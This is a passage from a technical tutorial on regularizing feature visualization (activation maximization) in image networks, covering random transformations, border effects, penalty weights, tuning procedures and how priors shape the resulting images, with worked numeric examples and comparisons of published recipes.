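Smaller shifts can be enough for small images. In Lucid, the open-source library released with the article, the demonstration of transformation robustness uses a 64 × 64 image with 2 pixels of padding and a jitter setting of 1 pixel. The demonstration keeps the rotation at 5 degrees each way but widens the scaling to between 0.91 and 1.1. At this size, scaling by 1.1 moves the edges about 3 pixels, more than the jitter does.

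### What happens at the border

A transformation can expose areas outside the image, which the program has to fill. If it fills them with black, a rotated image has black triangles in its corners. Many units detect the sharp edges of these triangles, so the optimization may build patterns around them that are unrelated to the rest of the image.

The 16-pixel padding in the 2017 recipe is about the right size to prevent this. Rotating a 224 × 224 image by 5 degrees moves its corners, which are 158 pixels from the centre, by 14 pixels. Adding a large shift in the same direction can still move them by more than the padding.

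*Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* avoids empty areas by wrapping the image around, so that pixels pushed off the left side reappear on the right. This puts a seam inside the frame where opposite edges meet. A pattern can form across the seam, and when the program shifts the image back, that pattern is split between the two edges.

Mahendran and Vedaldi instead feed the network a window that is T − 1 pixels narrower and shorter than the image. The window never has empty pixels, but it often leaves out the outermost pixels of the image. With T = 8, it includes the first column in only one of the eight horizontal shifts, the second column in two, and so on. A seven-pixel band along the border therefore receives fewer updates and develops more slowly. The simplest remedy is to optimize a slightly larger image than needed and crop the band at the end.

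### Recipes from 2025

The 2017 method is still in use. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, applied it to directions in ResNet50 that are supposed to represent concepts such as "car" or "horse". They found each direction by training a linear classifier to separate 50 images with the concept from 50 without it. For the visualizations, they kept the default rotation, scaling and cropping of a public implementation. The images for "car" showed car parts but also patches of road and vegetation, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned the usual surroundings of cars. Other directions, trained to match the outlines of the objects, produced images with less background.

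Random changes need not be geometric. In *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025) studied an image classifier in which each patch of the image takes its own route through a set of modules. They recorded the routes of a photograph's patches, then optimized a new image so that its patches took the same routes. They jittered the image by 6 pixels, rotated it by up to 10 degrees and scaled it by up to 10 percent, then applied two more changes from a 2022 study of vision transformers by Ghiasi and colleagues.

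One of these is a colour shift. It multiplies each colour channel by e^σ and adds ε, where σ and ε are random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The same σ and ε apply to every pixel of the channel. As written, this is a drastic change for an image with values between 0 and 1. In about a third of draws, the multiplication makes a channel more than 2.7 times or less than 0.37 times as strong. An image can then reliably excite its target only through shapes and contrasts, not particular colours.

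The other change is random noise at every pixel. Its variance falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the run's 2,048 steps. Noise affects small patterns more than large ones because it averages out over an area. At the start, its standard deviation is 1 for a single pixel but only 1/16 for the average of a 16 × 16 patch. Cowsik and colleagues therefore expect large features to stabilize first and finer ones to follow as the noise declines. The schedule thus resembles optimizing from coarse to fine, although the image stays at full size throughout.

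They tried the method on photographs of a hummingbird, a Welsh springer spaniel and a bell pepper. The model classified the first optimized image as a hummingbird, with a probability of 0.55, and the second as a papillon, another breed of dog, with 0.44. It classified the third as a spotlight, with 0.48, followed by a matchstick and a candle. The colour shift may have worsened the pepper result, because a pepper's colour is distinctive, but only a run without the shift could confirm that. The recipe also includes preconditioning and a smoothness penalty, so it is unclear from these results how much each transformation contributed.

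### When the unit does not share the invariance

Every transformation relies on an assumption about the unit. Rotating the image makes sense if the unit responds to its pattern at slightly different angles, and shifting makes sense if position matters little. If the assumption is wrong, the optimization favors a pattern that still activates the unit when transformed over the pattern that activates it most.

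If a unit detects a vertical line 100 pixels long and 3 pixels wide, rotating the image by 5 degrees moves the ends of the line by 4.4 pixels, so roughly the outer third of the line no longer overlaps the unit's template. If the unit is linear, its optimized image is the average of all the rotated templates. That average looks like a bow tie, narrow in the middle and fanned out at both ends, even though the unit detects a straight line.

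A large range can also replace the pattern entirely. Suppose that vertical stripes give another unit an activation of 100, which falls by 5 for every degree of rotation and reaches zero at 20 degrees. Concentric rings give it 60 at any angle. These are the averages:

| Range of rotation | Stripes | Rings | Better image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | Stripes |
| ±5° | 87.5 | 60 | Stripes |
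| ±16° | 60 | 60 | Equal |
| ±20° | 50 | 60 | Rings |

With rotations of ±5 degrees, the method still finds the right pattern. At ±20 degrees, it produces rings, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the unit has no preferred orientation. Scaling can likewise hide that a unit responds to one size, and colour shifts can hide that it responds to one colour.

Units tuned to position also occur in real networks. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that, for concepts such as "building", the classifier often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there would indicate an outdoor scene. They discovered this with maps of the parts of a photograph that contributed to the classifier's decision. Other visualization methods did not easily reveal it.

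They don't blame the random transformations, and jitter is probably not the whole explanation. Neighbouring positions in that layer are 32 pixels apart, while the shifts in the 2017 recipe add up to at most 24 pixels, which would weaken a feature tied to one corner but not eliminate it. A patch of sky in the corner of an optimized image is also easy to overlook. If a unit may depend on position, it is worth repeating the run without shifts and checking the corners.

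### Choosing and checking the range

Before optimizing, a researcher can test the assumption that the unit tolerates these transformations. They shift, rotate and rescale a few photographs that strongly excite the unit, by increasing amounts, and record its activation. If the activation stays nearly constant up to 10 degrees of rotation but drops by half at 20, a range of 5 or 10 degrees is safe. Photographs contain little of the high-frequency noise that jitter is meant to remove, so a drop in activation reflects what the unit responds to.

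Running the optimization with several ranges gives a second check. *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks* (Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi, 2019) compared images made with jitter of 0, 1, 6, 12 and 20 pixels for networks that mark tumours in brain scans. It also varied the strength of two other regularizers, total variation and a penalty that pulls the image towards the average scan. Jitter had the most visible effect, and two or three pixels were enough to reduce the noise and bring out clear shapes. The paper's main images used shifts of about 8 pixels and rotations of about 10 degrees.

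The clearer shapes may be wrong. Natekar and colleagues say that it remains unclear whether their images reflect what the filters detect, and that the medical meaning of the settings needs further study. The scans in their dataset are aligned to a common template, so a network could learn that certain tissue always appears in a certain place. Invariance to shifts is therefore a less natural assumption for these scans than for ordinary photographs. Since shifts of 2 or 3 pixels already removed much of the noise, the smaller range would be safer.

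In general, noise should disappear within the first few pixels of jitter, and the main pattern should remain similar over a wide range. If the pattern keeps changing as the range grows, the transformations are shaping it. The runs should start from the same random noise so that none of the differences come from the starting image. Varying one transformation at a time also helps. For example, if stripes turn into rings only as the rotation range increases, the unit probably has a preferred orientation.

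A third check is to shift the finished image one pixel at a time and plot the activation. A smooth, slow decline suggests a real preference for position. A sharp drop after one pixel, followed by a recovery when the shift equals the stride of an early layer, suggests that a grid pattern has survived. A wider jitter range may not remove that pattern, because it would include more of the shifts at which the pattern lines up again. Adding a little rescaling or a penalty on high frequencies is more likely to work.

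## Combining the constraints and setting their strengths

Most programs for activation maximization use several constraints at once, each with its own strength. The strengths interact. For example, a strong smoothing penalty may leave little noise for jitter to remove. Mahendran and Vedaldi designed their penalties so that a researcher has to set little more than one number. Other researchers have searched hundreds of combinations or tuned one setting at a time, judging the images by eye in both cases.

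### One objective and one constant

Mahendran and Vedaldi look for the image that minimizes

R_range(x) + R_TV(x) + C · ℓ(x)

The first two terms are penalties on pixel range and total variation. The third, ℓ, decreases as the network's response approaches the desired one. The constant C weights ℓ against the prior, so raising C favours images that produce the desired response over smooth images with moderate contrast.

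Changing ℓ changes the task. In inversion, the program reconstructs a photograph from the activations of one layer, using

ℓ(x) = ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖²

where Φ(x) is the list of the layer's activations for the image x, and Φ₀ is the same list for the photograph. A perfect match gives 0, and an image that leaves the whole layer at zero gives 1. For activation maximization, ℓ(x) = −a(x)/Z, where Z brings the activation to a standard scale. The same formula also covers a task close to DeepDream.

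Each penalty is about 1 for a reasonable image, so the size of C is easy to interpret. Here are two possible reconstructions of the same photograph:

| Image | Sum of the two penalties | Error ℓ | Total at C = 1 | Total at C = 20 | Total at C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 2 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 6 | 22 |
| Noisy | 5 | 0.10 | 5.1 | 7 | 15 |

The smooth image has the lower total until C reaches 30. After that, the noisy image's smaller error outweighs its larger penalties.

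C also shifts the balance between the two penalties. For a linear unit, pixel values would grow as the fifth root of C under the range penalty alone and in proportion to C under the total variation (TV) penalty alone. Raising C from 1 to 300 would multiply them by 3.1 and 300, respectively. A large C therefore mostly relaxes the smoothing, while the range penalty still limits the contrast.

The scale Z is harder to choose, because activations differ greatly between networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi set Z = Mρ², where M is the unit's highest activation on the ImageNet validation photographs and ρ is the width of its receptive field in pixels. Taken literally, this makes ℓ equal to −1/ρ² when the unit's activation reaches M. For a unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, with ρ = 163, that is about −0.00004, far smaller than 1 in magnitude. When reimplementing the method, it is therefore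 safer to print the size of each term for a typical image before relying on C = 1.

### What the inversion experiments found

Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the effect of C on inversion, where the original photograph provides a standard of comparison. They reconstructed 100 photographs from every layer of AlexNet. With a large enough C, the error ℓ stayed between 10 and 20 percent even for the deepest layers. Because only deep layers tolerate strong regularization, Mahendran and Vedaldi lowered C with depth:

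| C | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | First three convolutional layers | First ten convolutional layers |
| 100 | Fourth | Eleventh |
| 20 | Fifth | Twelfth and thirteenth |
| 1 | All later layers | All later layers |

To test whether the starting noise mattered, they reconstructed 24 photographs from 24 random starts each. The standard deviation of the error across starts was about 0.02 or less, except at C = 1, where the strong prior made the outcome depend more on the start. Deep layers need a strong prior, so using several starts is most helpful for those layers.

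Mahendran and Vedaldi also checked whether AlexNet gave a reconstruction the same class label as the original. With a suitable C for each layer, it did in more than 80 percent of cases for most layers. This is a weak test of how the images look, because the same network produced and labelled them, and some odd-looking reconstructions from deep layers passed. When Baust and colleagues used a second network to label their images, the share of correct labels never exceeded 44 percent, though their networks and penalties were also different.

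To measure readability, the researchers showed images to 13 people who were unfamiliar with this line of research. The images were reconstructions of 25 photographs from four AlexNet layers: the first pooling layer, the third convolutional layer, the last pooling layer and the class outputs. Each reconstruction had three versions, with no regularization (C = ∞), weak regularization (C = 100) and strong regularization (C = 1). Participants saw two versions at a time and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. The researchers discarded each person's first five votes as practice.

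Voters preferred at least weak regularization to none at every layer, and clearly preferred strong regularization at the deepest layers. They were asked about ease of understanding, so their votes don't measure which version was closer to what the layer encodes.

For activation maximization, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept C = 1 for units at every depth instead of reusing these values. Better evidence that depth matters here too comes from *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021), which visualizes filters throughout several classifiers. It uses no TV penalty for the first layer and increases the penalty's weight linearly with depth. A second penalty, which keeps the statistics of the first layer's activations close to those from training, follows the same schedule. However, the rising weights were a design choice rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

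Even with carefully scaled penalties, the same settings can produce different kinds of images on different networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi got much more saturated colours for VGG-16's convolutional channels than for those of VGG-M, a shallower network. They attribute this to VGG-16's lack of normalization layers. VGG-16's channel images also contained many tiny blobs, while its class images had washed-out colours and showed larger objects.

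### A random search over 300 settings

Yosinski and colleagues had five numbers to set: the strength of the decay, the width of the blur, the number of steps between blurs, and two clipping thresholds. They drew 300 random combinations, looked at the resulting images, and chose four that complemented one another. Trying every combination of four values for each number would have taken 4⁵ = 1,024 runs per unit.

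| Decay θ | Blur width | Steps between blurs | Clipping by norm (percentile) | Clipping by contribution (percentile) | Images for the class "gorilla" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50 | 0 | A sparse set of important regions |
| 0.3 | 0 | – | 20 | 0 | High-frequency patterns |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Low-frequency patterns; the best single setting |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90 | Sparse, as each clipping clears 90 percent of the pixels |

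Each of the four combinations uses only two regularizers, although the search allowed all of them at once. No two combinations use the same pair, so if a gorilla's face appears under all four, no single regularizer can be responsible for it. If fur appears only in the second row, it could be noise that a blur would have removed, or real texture that the other three settings suppress. Yosinski and colleagues made nine images per setting from different random starts, so readers can separate the effect of the setting from that of the starting point.

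Random search can find good settings with relatively few draws. If the draws cover the whole range of settings evenly, 300 draws have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of the best 1 percent, and 60 draws have the same chance of including one of the best 5 percent. Recognizing the good settings is harder. Yosinski and colleagues knew that the unit stood for gorillas, so they may have favoured settings that produce recognizable gorillas. The best setting for a hidden unit, whose meaning is unknown, could be different.

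### Which constraints add something

A regularizer that works well alone may add nothing to a combination. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune compared several priors on class outputs of a network much like AlexNet. TV alone gave images as good as TV with jitter, and both sets looked better than those from earlier methods. A Gaussian blur that narrowed during the run did as well as TV, as long as it was combined with jitter.

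Mahendran and Vedaldi, by contrast, found that jitter made structures larger and crisper. The two results may be compatible. Nguyen and colleagues run 100 TV iterations after each step, which removes much of the fine noise that jitter would otherwise suppress, while a single penalty term in the objective may leave more of it. Jitter's value therefore seems to depend on the smoothing already in place, but Nguyen and colleagues describe their comparisons as preliminary and judged them by eye.

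Jitter did not fix two other faults, unnatural colours and repeated fragments such as several ostrich heads without bodies. To reduce repetition, Nguyen and colleagues started with very strong smoothing, which tends to leave a single blurry object in the middle, and then sharpened it in five phases. The first three phases have 150 steps each and optimize only crops near the centre. Over these phases, the weight λ, which keeps the smoothed image close to the unsmoothed one, rises from 0.001 to 0.08 and then to 2, weakening the smoothing by a factor of 2,000. The learning rate falls from 11 to 6 and then to 1, so that new fragments are less likely to form, and the canvas grows from 227 to 272 and then 327 pixels across. The fourth phase sharpens the centre alone for 30 steps, and the last allows crops anywhere for 10 steps.

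To improve the colours, they started from an average of 15 similar training photographs instead of noise. Averaging 15 worked better than averaging 1, 50, 100 or 200. An average photograph already has a plausible layout, and adding the centred schedule brought no substantial further improvement.

Random colour shifts, like those in the recipe of Cowsik and colleagues, can also replace some penalties. *Plug-In Inversion* (2022) uses them to create images for a chosen class. In its experiments, the shifts made more of the class visible and removed the need for hard-to-tune penalties, such as an L2 penalty. The colours came out less natural, so the method suits researchers mainly interested in shapes.

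### Different settings for different targets

Szokalski and Modrzejewski give the most detailed comparison of settings for two kinds of target. They studied one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates an image by removing noise over many steps. Some targets were raw channels of the layer, and the others were sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features, each meant to carry one concept.

They tuned one setting at a time, usually at four strengths, and kept a change only if the images looked better. These are the final settings:

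| Setting | Raw channels | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of steering for the starting image | 50 | 500 |
| Filter that weakens high frequencies in the gradient | On | On |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Steps | 100 | 100 |
| Jitter, rotation, scaling | 1, 5°, 1.1 | 1, 5°, 1.1 |
| TV penalty | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gaussian smoothing of the gradient | 0.5 | 0 |
| Range penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Penalty on mean and standard deviation | 0 | 0.5 |
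| Added noise | Varies by channel | Varies by feature |

The last row refers to noise that the program can add to the latent before each forward pass, because the generator normally receives partly noisy inputs. The noise helped some targets and harmed others, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski tried each target with and without it and reported the better result.

The columns differ mainly in the smoothing. A TV penalty of 0.5 gave the best images for four of the six raw channels in the sweep, while omitting the penalty worked best for four of the six SAE features. Even the weakest TV penalty began to wash out the structure of most SAE features, and stronger ones left nearly uniform images.

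The right amount of smoothing may depend on how fine the pattern is, rather than on whether a sparse autoencoder is used. Smoothing blurs thin lines early, and one of the six features responds to cables while another produced diagonal strokes. Among the raw channels, the one with fine, feather-like textures also looked best without TV. The sample is small and selective, since Szokalski and Modrzejewski continued only with the six channels and six features whose starting images looked most promising.

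*SALVE*, by Flovik, shows that SAE features can need a TV penalty. Starting from random noise, it used both an L2 and a TV penalty to produce a golf-ball texture for an SAE feature of ResNet-18, a small image classifier. At each step, it pads the image with 16 pixels of mid-grey (0.5), shifts it by up to 8 pixels, rescales and rotates it at random, and crops the centre to 224 × 224. Flovik gives the penalty weights and the ranges of rotation and scaling only as symbols, so anyone repeating the experiment has to tune them again.

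These SAE features can also be negative, and Flovik ranks them by absolute value. If a feature is strongly negative for a class, maximizing it would produce the opposite of what the class contains. Checking the sign first shows whether to maximize or minimize the feature.

### Dependence on the starting image

Szokalski and Modrzejewski found that, in the layer they studied, starting from random noise produced only noise for every channel and feature they tested this way, despite the other regularizers. They obtained better starting images by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the layer's activations while the generator produces a picture. SAE features needed ten times the steering strength of raw channels before the picture changed noticeably.

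A steered start can put content into the image that the optimization did not produce. At a steering strength of 1,000, the starting image for one feature was already a clear picture of flowers, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose 500 to leave the optimization more freedom. In another test, a house-like shape that appeared for one channel came from the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices, because the same shape appeared for unrelated channels with the same seed.

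The strongest example avoids this problem. The steered images for one feature were generic grey-beige pictures with no consistent diagonals, but the optimized images all had strokes running from top left to bottom right, so the optimization must have added them. The photographs and paintings that activate the feature most strongly share the same diagonal composition and little else.

Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar in a fully connected layer of their network. One neuron's image turned into a turtle with goggles whether the starting average showed human faces or cars. In convolutional layers and class outputs, the results usually stayed close to the starting average. A pattern that appears from unrelated starting images is therefore better evidence about the unit than one already present in the starting image.

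### Brain scans as a test case

Regularization recipes for photographs need further changes for medical images. Eitel and colleagues used scans of 1,854 people from the UK Biobank, a large health database, to train two networks to detect artificial lesions and a third to classify the person's sex. The artificial lesions are useful for tuning because the researchers know exactly what the network should have learned.

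In their recipe, "jitter" means a random change of brightness rather than the usual shift. The program applies most transformations only at every 50th of 256 steps, so each occurs about five times in a run and there is little averaging. The recipes in the previous section draw a new transformation at every step and can average over hundreds of them.

Rotation, translation and resizing left artefacts at the image edges. Random crops zoomed in strongly and smoothed the result. Some combinations of transformations worked better than the same transformations alone. Brightness changes softened the edge artefacts from rotation, and rotation reduced the harsh contrast from brightness changes.

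The images for the sex classifier remained hard to interpret, unlike those for the lesion detectors, even though the classifier was 92 percent accurate. Eitel and colleagues suggest that it may have had too little training data. Classifying sex may also depend on slight differences across the whole brain, which no single repeated pattern can show.

### Why published weights rarely transfer

Published penalty weights differ by several orders of magnitude. Szokalski and Modrzejewski use 0.5 for TV. *VITAL* (2025), which compares several methods on ImageNet classes, uses 0.0001 for an earlier method called DeepInversion and 0.00001 for one variant of its own method.

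These numbers are a poor guide to how strong the smoothing is. One program may average the differences between pixels, while another adds them up. For a 224 × 224 image, which has 50,176 pixels, a weight of 0.5 on the average has about the same effect as a weight of 0.00001 on the sum. Changing the range of pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 also makes every difference 255 times as large, and a squared penalty 65,025 times as large. The scale of the unit's activation varies from layer to layer as well. A published weight is therefore a usable starting point only for the same code, network and layer.

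### A tuning procedure

The following order changes the settings that affect everything else first.

1. Fix the objective and the input format. Maximize the raw class score, and give the network images in the format it expects. Record the unit's activation on its most exciting photographs and on about five images of random noise. The noise baseline can be far from zero. In the brain model that Bladon and Bent studied, noise gave the motion area MT an activation of −0.21. The optimized image reached 0.49, which is 0.70 above noise.

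2. Choose six to ten units for tuning, from early, middle and late layers. Include some with known answers, such as first-layer filters, whose weights are visible, or units in a network trained on an artificial pattern. Choosing only units whose first images look promising would hide the cases in which the method fails.

3. With nothing but a limit on pixel values, find a step size and a number of steps that raise the activation above that of the best photographs. Then leave both alone. More steps are not always better: in Stable Diffusion, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 gave clean images, while 1,000 to 2,000 produced high-frequency artefacts.

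4. Turn on a gradient filter and small random transformations, such as shifts of a few pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. For units in the first layers, leave out the shifts. If every run still ends in noise, try a structured starting image and show it next to the result.

5. Add one smoothing penalty. Start at zero and raise the weight in factors of ten, then in smaller steps. Bladon and Bent chose the smallest weight that visibly suppressed fine texture without changing the coarse structure, which is a good rule for any penalty of this kind.

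6. Sweep the remaining settings one at a time, at four strengths including zero. Six settings then take 24 runs per unit and seed, compared with 4⁶ = 4,096 for every combination. At a minute per run, roughly the speed that Szokalski and Modrzejewski report, that is 24 minutes instead of 68 hours. This shortcut can miss interactions. Someone who started with strong TV, for instance, might conclude that jitter is useless and never learn how well it works with a narrowing blur. Trying about 60 random combinations at the end is a reasonable safeguard.

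7. Freeze the settings and run them on units that played no part in the tuning. If early and late layers need different settings, compare units only within the same group.

Using the same seeds for every setting means that differences between images come from the setting. *VITAL* uses three seeds, Szokalski and Modrzejewski use five, as do Bladon and Bent, and Yosinski and colleagues show nine images per setting. If a setting fails for one seed in three, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 70 percent with three seeds, 87 percent with five and 97 percent with nine. Five seeds are enough for most sweeps, and nine are better for the final images.

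A published set of runs should also be complete. Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face their program ever produced. They disclose this in the caption, but a reader who looks only at the pictures would overestimate how reliably the method produces clear faces.

The table lists common faults and the first change to try for each.

| What the image shows | Likely cause | First change to try |
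|---|---|---|
| Fine, repeating texture | Weak regularization, or too many steps | Add small shifts and rescaling, then a little TV; shorten the run |
| Soft edges and missing texture | Too much smoothing | Lower the TV weight or narrow the blur during the run |
| Greyish colours in a latent-space image | Range penalty too strong | Lower its weight |
| Many pixels at their limits | A hard cap without a soft range penalty | Add the soft penalty |
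| Many copies of one fragment | Fine detail forming everywhere at once | Start at low resolution, or optimize the centre first |
| Implausible colours | A start from noise | Start from an average of similar photographs |
| Abstract colour without structure | Transformations too large | Reduce the ranges of shift, rotation and scaling |
| Bright or dark bands at the border | Empty areas exposed by the transformations | Pad with mid-grey and crop the border |
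| A blank image | Decay too strong, or an inactive unit | Weaken the decay or take larger steps |
| The same shape for unrelated units | The starting image or the seed | Change the seed and discard shapes that vanish |

Sometimes no setting helps, because the target has no clear visual pattern of its own. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) combined a TV penalty, jitter, colour shifts and Gaussian smoothing, and tested the recipe on 38 models. It worked for units in the feed-forward layers, which process each image patch separately. The images for keys, queries and values, the numbers a transformer uses to exchange information between patches, were not interpretable and looked alike in early and deep layers. If several units in one part of a network fail under settings that work elsewhere, choosing a different target is likely to help more than further tuning.

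## Choosing how strong the prior should be

Tuning can make an image clearer, but it doesn't settle how much of the image should come from the constraints. *Feature Visualization* places the options on a spectrum:

| Strength | Method | What limits the image |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | No regularization | Nothing, so the result resembles an adversarial example |
| | Frequency penalties | Fine detail has a cost |
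| | Transformation robustness | The image must excite the unit after small changes |
| | Learned prior | A model trained on photographs must find the image plausible |
| Strongest | Dataset examples | The image must be an existing photograph |

Weak constraints add few misleading correlations, but the images may have little to do with how the network behaves on photographs. Strong constraints give realistic images, but these may show things that merely accompany what the unit detects. Generative networks are a fairly strong constraint, and *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses them to picture what excites a brain region or a network unit.

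### The prior as a probability

Much of the spectrum fits one formula. The search maximizes

βa(x) + log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability density of the image x under the prior, and β sets the weight of the activation. (This β is unrelated to the exponent in the total variation penalty.) The constant C in Mahendran and Vedaldi's objective plays the same role.

If a(x) is the logarithm of a class probability, by Bayes' rule the best image at β = 1 is the most probable image of that class. *Feature Visualization* therefore describes class probabilities as a principled target when the prior is a strong generative model, although they work poorly with weak priors. For a hidden unit, no value of β has such an interpretation, so the researcher has to choose one.

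At β = 1, a penalty R(x) corresponds to a prior proportional to exp(−R(x)). Each penalty therefore amounts to an assumption about which images are common:

| Constraint | Images with high probability |
|---|---|
| L2 penalty λ‖x‖² | Independent pixels, each Gaussian with variance 1/(2λ) |
| Hard cap on pixel values | Any image within the cap, all equally probable |
| Total variation, exponent 1 | Neighbouring pixels that mostly differ little, with occasional jumps |
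| Total variation, exponent 2 | Neighbouring pixels with Gaussian differences, so large jumps are very rare |
| Gaussian blur after each step | Independent waves, with variance ηh/(1 − h) at each frequency |
| Dataset search | The photographs in the dataset and nothing else |

The entry for blur follows from an earlier result. With blurring at every step, a wave with a constant gradient G levels off at an amplitude of hηG/(1 − h), where η is the step size and h is the fraction of the wave's amplitude that one blur lets through. A Gaussian prior with variance v would give an amplitude of vG, so the two match when v = ηh/(1 − h). Halving the step size therefore halves the prior's variance at every frequency, which makes the same blur a stronger constraint.

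Some constraints don't correspond to any prior p(x). Clipping the pixels that contribute least to the activation doesn't, because the choice of pixels depends on the unit as well as the image. Filtering the gradient doesn't either, because it changes the steps the search takes but not its objective.

Transformation robustness replaces a(x) with its average over the random transformations and leaves p(x) unchanged. In effect, the researcher visualizes a slightly different unit that responds only to patterns that still activate the original unit after being transformed.

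### A unit with three weights

A small example shows what each kind of prior adds. Suppose images have only three features: A, B and a fine noise pattern. A linear unit with weights w = (1, 0, 5) does not respond to B, and responds five times as strongly to the noise as to A.

Let the prior be Gaussian, with the average image at zero. Its covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The objective is then, up to a constant,

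βw·x − ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x

and setting its gradient, βw − Σ⁻¹x, to zero gives

x = βΣw

Here β affects only the contrast, while Σ determines the pattern. Suppose that A and B each have variance 1 in the data and a correlation of 0.9, and that the noise has variance 0.01:

```
        1     0.9   0
Σ  =    0.9   1     0
        0     0     0.01
```

Multiplying this matrix by the weights gives (1, 0.9, 0.05). The table compares the result with those of three weaker constraints, leaving out the factor β.

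| Constraint | A | B | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on contrast only (all variances 1, no correlations) | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Noise pattern made rare (variances 1, 1 and 0.01, no correlations) | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Limit on contrast, plus jitter that reverses the noise half the time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full statistics of the data | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

When the prior favors no pattern over another, noise dominates the image. Using the full statistics removes the noise but also adds B at 90 percent of A's strength, even though the unit ignores B. B appears because A rarely occurs without it. At β = 1, deleting B leaves the activation at 1.25 but makes the image about eight times less probable.

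The two middle rows remove the noise without adding B. The spectrum therefore combines how strongly a method suppresses noise with how many correlations it brings in, although the two can vary separately. But jitter can still hide a fine pattern that the unit responds to.

Smoothing also introduces correlations, but over short distances. If A and B are neighbouring pixels instead of objects, the same calculation describes a blur, and the image for a unit that responds to one pixel contains both. A smoothness penalty can add a few neighbouring pixels, while a generative model might add an arm or a background.

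Each entry of Σw is the covariance between a feature and the unit's activation across the dataset. Averaging all the photographs, weighted by their activations, would give the same pattern. With an accurate prior, the optimized image therefore shows the features that accompany a high activation, whether or not they cause it.

### Why keep the prior weak

Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of dumbbells with arms attached, and the arms are informative because the prior was weak. They describe a constraint on simple image statistics, such as the correlation between neighbouring pixels. This constraint contains no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the network. They conclude that the network had failed to separate the dumbbell from the weightlifter, perhaps because its training images never showed one without the other. They recommend visualization as a way to find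 such mistakes in training.

A generative model trained on the same photographs would probably have learned the same association. It might have added arms even if the class output ignored them, so their appearance would have revealed little about the classifier. The three-feature example shows how much evidence a strong prior can hide. Here are three units that differ only in their weight on B:

| Weight on B | B as a share of A, no correlations in the prior | B as a share of A, correlation of 0.9 in the prior |
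|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.73 |

The three images are easy to tell apart without correlations, but with them all three show both features at similar strength, even though B raises the first unit's activation and lowers the third's. A researcher looking at the third image would probably conclude that the third unit detects B.

The post shows only images for the dumbbell result, with no measurement. Painting over the arms and checking whether the dumbbell score fell would have tested the explanation directly. *Feature Visualization* mentions that the same work also explored a richer statistical prior for class images, a mixture of Gaussians.

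### Why make it stronger

Training shapes a network's responses only to images like those it has seen, so its response to any other image may mean very little. In the example, the unit's weight on the noise is five times its weight on A, but in photographs the noise contributes only 5² × 0.01 = 0.25 to the variance of the activation, while A contributes 1. If the noise pattern never occurred in photographs, its weight could be 5 or 500 without changing the response to any of them. An image full of noise would therefore reflect the weights accurately but be a poor guide to how the unit behaves in use.

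In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues suggested that overly weak priors may explain why earlier attempts to generate recognizable images from classifiers had mostly failed. A common explanation had been that a classifier learns only what distinguishes the classes, so it might recognize jaguars by their spots without learning that they have four legs. With better hand-made priors, Yosinski and colleagues obtained images of beetles with coherent structure spanning more than 100 pixels. They expected a more realistic p(x), whether designed or learned, to bring out more of what the network had learned.

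Like the dumbbells, the beetles are good evidence because the regularizers could not have produced a whole object themselves. Blurring relates only nearby pixels, and decay acts on each pixel separately. A generative prior would probably have given more realistic beetles, but their coherence would no longer have shown that the classifier had learned the insect's overall shape. The argument for stronger priors therefore holds best for priors that suppress unnatural patterns without containing whole objects.

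### Patches of real photographs

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, built a prior of intermediate strength from small pieces of photographs to correct the unnatural colours of earlier visualizations. They started from copies of one photograph with its red, green and blue channels shuffled, and optimized each copy to match the original's activations in the last pooling layer of an AlexNet-style network. The six resulting images had very different colours, yet their activations were within 1 percent of the original's. The layer evidently contains little information about overall colour, so the starting image or the prior has to supply it.

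Their regularizer adds a third term to the usual two:

R(x) = R_α‖x‖² + R_β‖∇x‖² + R_γ Σ‖x̃ₚ − D̃ₚ‖²

The first term limits the pixel values, and the second penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. In the third, x̃ₚ is a patch of the image and D̃ₚ is the most similar patch in a database of photographs. Before comparing patches, the program subtracts the mean of the whole image and divides by its standard deviation, so that a bad initial colour balance does not lead to poor matches. It then alternates between finding the best match for every patch and updating the image with those matches fixed.

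To reconstruct a photograph, Wei and colleagues used a database of a million patches of 67 × 67 pixels, each stored with the activations it produced. They retrieved patches whose activations resembled those of the photograph. On 100 photographs, they measured the distance between the reconstruction and the original, relative to the norm of the original:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi's method, starting from noise | 0.51 |
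| The same method, starting from retrieved patches | 0.45 |
| Patch penalty added | 0.32 |

The penalty thus helps more than a good starting image alone. But the layer barely responds to overall colour, so much of the improvement probably comes from the database, which supplies the colours that usually accompany the activations. Colour corresponds to feature B here. Adding these colours helps recover a photograph, but when visualizing a unit, a natural colour doesn't show that the unit responds to it.

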